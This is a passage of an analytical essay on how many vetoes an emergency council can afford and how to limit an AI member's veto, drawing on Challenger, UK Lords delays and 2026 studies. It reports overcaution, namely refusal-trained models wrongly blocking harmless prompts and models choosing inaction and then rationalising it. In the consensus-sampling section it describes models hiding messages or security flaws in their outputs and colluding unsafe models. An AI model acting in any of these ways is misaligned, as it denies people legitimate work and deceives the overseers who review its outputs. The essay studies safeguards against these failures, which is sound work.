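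MacIntyre concedes that four cases are weak evidence. The Philippines also started with less short-term foreign debt than Thailand, which may have spared it some of the damage. Pepinsky (2008), in *Capital Mobility and Coalitional Politics*, points out that Malaysia and Indonesia both lacked real checks on their leaders but adopted radically different policies, and he looks to the coalitions that supported each regime for the explanation. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the number of veto holders affects how easily a government can change course but doesn't determine which course it chooses.

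### Why famous cases mislead

People remember B-59 because an objection may have prevented a nuclear war, and *Challenger* because managers overrode an objection and seven people died. Both stories make objectors look good. Few people write about an objector who stopped a launch that would have gone well, partly because nobody could know that it would have.

Suppose veto holders object in 100 emergencies and are right in 10 of them. If historians write about all 10 of those but only 9 of the other 90, the objectors will have been right in more than half of the recorded cases.

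The *Challenger* investigation documented some of the forgotten cases, in which a warning was overridden and no disaster followed. NASA formally restricted launches in 1985 because of damage to the booster seals, and Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row, all of which returned safely. Those flights helped make the seventh waiver seem routine. Anyone estimating how often an ignored warning leads to disaster has to count them, even though they don't show that the waivers were wise.

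A fair test would cover every urgent decision that somebody could veto, even those where nothing memorable happened. The Asian comparison comes closest, because MacIntyre included the four main South-East Asian countries in the crisis regardless of their results.

### Language models and deadlines

There appear to be no published experiments on groups of language models with both a veto holder and a deadline. The closest studies test either time limits or voting rules.

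In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated under a time limit. Some were told the total time only once, at the start. Others saw the number of seconds left at every turn, and a third group saw a short reminder of urgency at every turn, with no number. The models with reminders made the most deals, and those told the time only once made the fewest. The same model could reach agreement when the limit was a number of turns. It seems that the models could make concessions but did not respond to a time limit by making them.

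An AI member told at the start that a decision is due by noon might behave as if it had no deadline. Reminding it of the deadline at every step could help, but the urgency might also push it to approve proposals it should block. The experiment can't settle that question because it counted deals, and more deals are not always better.

Time limits might also change how a model reasons. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulates group discussions in which agents are told that reasoning briefly gives them more chances to speak. A real council in a hurry might give its AI similar instructions. In the start-and-stop dilemmas described earlier, thinking step by step halved the models' average omission bias. Hurrying a model could therefore make it favour inaction more, though nobody has tested this on votes.

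A council with limited computing could run several AI voters or let a single AI think for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in a mathematical model. In one numerical example, a vote beat the single agent at every group size tested, from 3 to 201, when the correlation between the voters' errors was 0 or 0.2, but lost at every size when it was 0.5 or 0.8. The correlations found between different models, about 0.4, are just below the level at which the single agent starts to win in that example, while those between copies of one model are mostly well above it. Voters can work at the same time, however, so they may still be the better choice when speed matters more than the total computing used.

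*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested vetoes without a deadline, in a simulation where parties with private knowledge voted on changes to a shared rule. Under majority rule, two of three parties passed a change that harmed the third. Requiring unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct repair. A party could also get a false claim past everyone's veto, because the false value was still better than no change. These conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent tester had remeasured the disputed cases. But the simulated tester always knew the truth, so the remedy was guaranteed to work, and in a real emergency the measurement would take time.

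### How many vetoes an emergency can afford

The best number of veto holders depends on both their errors and the time they take to answer. Suppose a commander proposes an urgent action that has a 20% chance of being harmful. Each veto holder independently catches 80% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of sound ones. Each takes an hour on average to answer, and the commander waits for every answer. A harmful action that no one catches adds 10 points to the loss. The table shows the number of veto holders that gives the lowest expected loss.

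| Cost of each hour's wait | Best number if a wrong block costs 1 point | Best number if a wrong block costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 points | 2 | 1 |
| 1 point | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points | 0 | 0 |

A rocket launch belongs near the top of the middle column, because wrongly blocking it or delaying it by an hour does little damage. An evacuation belongs near the bottom of the last column. If only 5% of urgent actions were harmful, the best number of veto holders would be zero in every row of that column, even if they all answered instantly.

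A fast AI moves a council to the top row but can't change its column. Three fast AI veto holders may be worth having if a safe state exists and the models detect different dangers. Without a safe state, a second AI veto holder makes this council worse off even though it adds no delay, because its extra false blocks do more damage than it prevents.

Distributed vetoes help most when an action is irreversible and waiting does little harm, as on the night before *Challenger* flew. Even then, the veto holder must be able to keep objecting when everyone else wants to proceed. Vetoes do the most damage when the problem gets worse between meetings and each holder has a separate reason to block, as in Thailand. An emergency can also change from one kind to the other, so a council that was right to wait while a fire was 50 kilometres away needs a different rule once the fire reaches the only road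 out.

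## Ways to limit a veto

A council can limit which proposals its AI member can block, how long a block lasts, who can overturn it, or how often the AI can block. It can also combine these limits with a higher blocking quorum or an ordinary "no" vote. Compared with a full veto, which can permanently block any proposal, each limit lets through more sound proposals and more harmful ones, in proportions that differ widely between limits.

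The table shows the estimated effects of six limits at the example company, compared with the AI's full veto. Each estimate depends on invented assumptions, which are given in the description of that limit.

| Effect of the AI's objection | Extra harms stopped a year | Extra sound proposals lost | Lost per harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks any proposal for good | 6.4 | 48 | 7.5 |
| Blocks only proposals on listed subjects | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
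| Delays the proposal for three months | 3.2 | None (48 delayed) | – |
| Blocks unless all five directors override it | 6.1 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Blocks unless four of the five override it | 4.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Blocks, but only 20 times a year | 5.0 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Sends the proposal to careful review | 5.8 | 9.6 | 1.7 |

### A veto over listed subjects

The company could limit the AI's veto to a list of dangerous subjects, such as pathogens and explosives, and irreversible acts, such as destroying the only copy of a record. The AI would only advise on everything else. This removes every false block outside the list, but it also means the AI can't block harmful proposals that the list leaves out.

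Suppose the listed subjects cover 100 of the 1,000 proposals but include 10 of the 20 harmful ones. From the list, the board approves 4 harmful proposals and 88 sound ones, and the AI then blocks 3.2 of the harmful ones and 4.4 of the sound ones. This limited veto blocks half as many harmful proposals as a full veto would, but less than a tenth as many sound ones, because harmful proposals are more common on the list than elsewhere.

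This assumes that the AI is as accurate on listed subjects as on others, but a refusal-trained model may be least accurate on the listed ones, as the Claude models' refusals of harmless enzyme-design prompts suggest. If the AI wrongly blocked half of the sound proposals on listed subjects, the company would lose 44 sound proposals a year, almost as many as under a full veto, and stop only half as many harms. The company should therefore measure the AI's error rates on each subject before adding that subject to the list.

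Limiting the veto to a list of subjects also gives proposers a reason to misdescribe what a plan is about, so neither the proposer nor the AI should decide whether the list covers a proposal. A list of irreversible acts is harder to evade through wording, but people may disagree about which acts are irreversible.

### A veto that only delays

A suspensive veto delays a decision without stopping it for good. The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, has had one since 1911. It had blocked a government budget two years earlier. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the Parliament Act of 1911 barred the Lords from interfering in tax and spending and replaced their veto over other bills with a power to delay them by up to two parliamentary sessions. A second Act, in 1949, cut the delay to one year for most bills.

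The elected House of Commons can overrule the Lords only by passing the same bill again in the next session. *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) reports that only seven bills have become law this way since 1911. The power to delay can still matter, because a government may compromise or give up instead.

A delay can change the final decision. In 2025, the Commons passed, by 23 votes, a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives, but the bill ran out of time in the Lords. A member of the Commons then introduced an almost identical bill, which the Commons rejected by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). The extra time may have exposed flaws in the bill, or members may have changed their minds for other reasons.

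The British rule also discourages compromise, because the second bill has to be nearly identical to the first. The Commons can suggest amendments, but England and Fox report that it has formally done so only twice and that the Lords accepted none. A company could instead let proposers revise a plan during the delay.

Suppose the AI can delay a proposal for three months, and new evidence exposes half of the harmful proposals in that time. The company then stops 3.2 extra harms a year. In the earlier example, a sound proposal was worth $100,000, and a three-month delay reduced that value by about $5,000. Delaying 48 of them would cost the company $240,000 a year, compared with $4.8 million if the AI blocked them permanently. But if nobody looks for new evidence, the harmful proposals go ahead three months later.

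A delay becomes a full veto if a deadline arrives before the delay ends. In 2024, the UK government was trying to pass the Safety of Rwanda Bill, part of its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. According to the Hansard Society's *Two houses go to war*, the Lords could delay a bill for at least 13 months, but Parliament had only nine months left before an election. The government therefore could not have overruled the Lords in time. A council can reduce this problem by shortening the delay when a deadline is near, although even a short delay may be too long if there is no safe state.

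### Override by a larger majority

A council can let its other members overrule the AI if enough of them agree, as the US Congress can override a president's veto with two thirds of each chamber. On the lake council, the AI with an ideal rise of 1 blocks any rise above 2. If an override takes all five people, the council can approve anything up to 4. If it takes only four, the limit is 8.

An override can also take into account how many directors support a proposal beyond the simple majority needed to approve it. Suppose the company's directors judge proposals independently, and each objects to about 55% of harmful proposals and 13.5% of sound ones. Under majority rule, this gives the board its overall rejection rates of 60% for harmful proposals and 2% for sound ones. Of the sound proposals that the board approves, 88% have at least four votes, compared with 32% of the harmful ones. Letting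 four directors override the AI would therefore restore 42 of the 48 sound proposals that it wrongly blocks, but only 2 of the 6.4 harmful ones. This takes almost no extra work, because the directors have already voted.

The method works less well if directors make the same mistakes, for example because all five rely on the same misleading summary. The calculation also assumes that knowing the AI has objected doesn't change how directors vote. If they override every objection out of habit, the AI is only an adviser.

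### Veto budgets

A veto budget gives each member a limited amount of blocking power, so blocking one option leaves less for blocking others. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses veto budgets to decide which of several options a group should accept. Each member ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Members can pool their budgets, but nobody may help block an option they find acceptable.

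Suppose four members are considering ten suppliers, and blocking a supplier uses one unit. Each member has just under 2.5 units, so one member alone can block the two suppliers they rank lowest. Two members with the same ranking have just under 5 units together and can block four. All four members together can block only nine, so at least one supplier always remains. With an ordinary veto, a single member could block all ten.

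In this basic version, an objector has the same power against popular and unpopular options. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that divides the number of objectors by the number of people who approve the option. Among 100 people, 10 objectors facing 90 supporters can block their worst 11% of options, while 40 objectors facing 60 supporters can block their worst 67%. This works like an override that gradually gets easier as support grows.

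The researchers tested the rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question. In 50 cases, majority approval accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the basic budget. In 52 cases, the basic budget accepted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The weighted version did neither, because its definition rules out both.

These rules compare options side by side, but the company's proposals arrive one at a time. The company could instead give the AI 20 vetoes a year. If the AI used them on the proposals it found most suspicious, then under the bell-curve model it would stop 5 harms and block 15 sound proposals. If it vetoed the first 20 proposals it objected to, it would run out of vetoes in mid-May, having stopped about 2.4 harms and blocked about 18 sound proposals.

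A model with fixed prohibitions would probably use its budget in this second way. If it rejects anything that involves explosives, it has no reason to save a veto for a more dangerous proposal. Once its vetoes run out, it has to approve something it was trained to reject or refuse to take part, and under some voting rules a refusal blocks the proposal anyway. Proposers could also use up the budget with decoys before submitting their real plan. Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully, so their results do not cover such tactics.

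A council could exempt a short list of absolute prohibitions from the veto budget and ask the model to score all other proposals for risk. A simple program would then block only proposals that score above a threshold, set at a level that should lead to about 20 vetoes a year. Huang's experiments showed that models can give graded ratings, but nobody seems to have tested whether those ratings are good enough to ration vetoes.

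### A duty to give reasons

A council can also count an objection only if the AI gives a reason that somebody else can check. For example, "This contract is risky" would not count, but "The supplier's safety certificate expired in March" would, because a clerk could check it in minutes. This rule mainly prevents false blocks based on a proposal's wording. It also keeps an AI's refusal to give a verdict from counting as a veto, and it tells the proposer what to fix.

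The duty fails if the stated reason isn't the real one. Lee and colleagues suggested that models often settle on inaction first and then look for reasons. A model that objects to the word "pathogen" could probably find an expired certificate in a large file and cite that instead. The person checking should ask whether the reason is true and whether it would justify a block.

A strict standard of proof would also rule out some correct vetoes. Thiokol's engineers could not quantify the danger to *Challenger*, but anyone could have confirmed that no shuttle had launched in such cold. A council can allow such objections by accepting the lack of a relevant test as a checkable reason.

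Dong and colleagues set the weaker requirement that the council can always identify the members who blocked an option. This makes objectors accountable but does not show whether they were right.

### Referral to careful review

Under referral, the AI's objection sends a proposal to a careful reviewer, who makes the final decision. The reviewer could be a specialist, or two directors with a day to read the file. Suppose the reviewer reverses 80% of the AI's wrong blocks and 10% of its right ones. Of the 48 sound proposals that the AI objects to, 48 × 0.2 = 9.6 stay blocked. Of the 6.4 harmful ones, 6.4 × 0.9 = 5.8 stay blocked. The company loses 1.7 sound proposals for each extra harm it stops, instead of 7.5.

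Referral blocks about 38 fewer sound proposals a year than a full veto and lets through about 0.6 more harmful ones. Leaving aside the work of reviewing, a full veto is better only if letting through a harmful proposal is more than 60 times as bad as blocking a sound one.

The AI would refer about 54 proposals a year, or roughly one a week. If each review takes $4,000 of staff time, as an appeal did in the earlier example, the reviews would cost about $218,000 a year. The 38 rescued proposals are worth $3.8 million. With five independent AI reviewers, any of which could refer a proposal, the number of referrals would rise to about 225 a year.

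Reviewers also need spare capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the cost of referring a case depends on the state of the system, because experts can handle only so many. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, the average time to a decision is

1 ÷ (reviews possible per year − referrals per year).

A decision takes 8 days on average if the reviewer can handle 100 proposals a year, but about nine weeks if the reviewer can handle only 60, even though that is still enough to keep up.

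The company should not judge reviewers by overall accuracy, because 48 of the 54 referrals are false alarms. A reviewer who reversed every objection without reading the file would be right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for the careful reviewer in the example, but the AI's veto would then have no effect. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for evaluating human review as part of the system. The company could do this by testing its reviewer on old proposals whose outcomes it already knows.

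The company must also decide which verdicts to refer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The paper assigns a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" verdict is then worth checking if its chance of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" verdict only if its chance of error is above 33%. By the same reasoning, the company should also refer some of the AI's approvals, since a missed harm does more damage than a false block.

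A referral rule can also overwhelm reviewers when conditions are unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues applied their system to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data sent every case to review. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only with perfect reviewers who had unlimited time.

### Acting only on firm agreement

A council advised by several models could act when the models firmly agree and refer the proposal to a person when they don't. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a statistical rule for this. Three models debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and each gave a probability for every answer. The rule averaged these probabilities and kept every answer above a cut-off. The system acted if only one answer remained, while a person would choose if there were several.

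The researchers used questions with known answers to set a cut-off low enough to keep the correct answer about 95% of the time, a method called conformal prediction. By the final round, the cut-off was an average probability of 26% in mathematics but only 0.8% in health, where the models were more often confident in wrong answers.

The rule was useful because debate often led the models to agree on a wrong answer. They did so unanimously on 24% of the 1,963 questions on which they initially disagreed. The table compares the conformal rule with two simpler gates. One gate acts when the top answer's probability is high enough, and the other acts when the probabilities are concentrated on few answers. The researchers tuned all three on questions with known answers.

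| Rule | Wrong agreements stopped, all subjects | Correct agreements stopped, all subjects | Wrong agreements stopped, health | Correct agreements stopped, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal rule | 81.9% | 31.9% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Top probability | 79.7% | 33.5% | 95.5% | 86.6% |
| Concentration | 80.0% | 35.1% | 100% | 97.0% |

Across all subjects, the three rules performed about equally well. On health questions, the concentration gate stopped all 67 wrong agreements but also 325 of the 335 correct ones, so it was almost the same as sending everything to a person. The conformal rule had the same problem in law, where it stopped 97.5% of wrong agreements and 95.9% of correct ones.

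The conformal guarantee covers how often the correct answer survives, on average, for questions like those used to set the cut-off. It does not mean that a single surviving answer is 95% likely to be right, and it does not apply if the system stops the debate as soon as only one answer remains.

The guarantee could be nearly useless for the example company's votes. Because 98% of its proposals are sound, a rule that always kept only "approve" would include the right answer 98% of the time and still miss every harmful proposal. The company would need a separate cut-off for harmful proposals. With only 20 known examples of these, a 95% guarantee would require basing that cut-off on the one the models rated least suspicious.

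### Consensus sampling

An AI model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or a security flaw in a long program, and a reviewer who inspects the output may not find it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares how likely several models are to produce the same output, and abstains when they agree too little.

The method uses *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, has it produce an output, and calculates how likely each model was to produce that output. It then accepts the output with probability

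average of the *s* lowest probabilities ÷ average of all *k* probabilities.

If the method rejects an output, it tries again, and it abstains if all *R* attempts fail. Suppose there are three models and two are safe. If all three have a 4% chance of producing a particular output, the method always accepts it. If one model has a 30% chance and the other two have a 0.01% chance, the method accepts it only about once in 1,000 times. An output that only one model is likely to produce may contain something that model has hidden.

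Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, where *R* is the number of attempts allowed. If the two safest of three models each have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and *R* is 10, the overall risk is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the third model does. More attempts mean fewer abstentions but a higher limit on the risk. If the two safe models' output probabilities overlap by at least 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9 to the power *R*, which is 35% for 10 attempts and 12% for 20.

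The limit on risk is useful only if at least *s* models are safe on the given request. Limiting abstentions as well requires that a majority of the models be safe and tend to produce the same outputs. A shared blind spot can leave fewer than *s* models safe, and even safe models may rarely write the same long text. Risk can also build up over repeated use.

In a small test with 30 image requests, every image from one of the three sources contained a hidden credit card number. Choosing a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model.

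The method suits votes better than long texts because a vote has only two possible outputs. Suppose two safe models each approve 20% of harmful proposals and 95% of sound ones, and a corrupted third model always votes the wrong way. With one attempt, the method approves 20% of harmful proposals, the same as one safe model alone, while a majority vote would approve 36%. But it also abstains on 47.5% of sound proposals, so if the council counts abstentions as blocks, one corrupted model can stop nearly half of them.

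*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also criticises the method for abstaining often, and finds that the method becomes less safe when unsafe models collude. The paper proposes a version that never abstains. If every attempt fails, this version returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen to limit the influence of manipulated models. That could suit a chatbot that has to answer, but a council could no longer use abstentions to decide when to ask a person.
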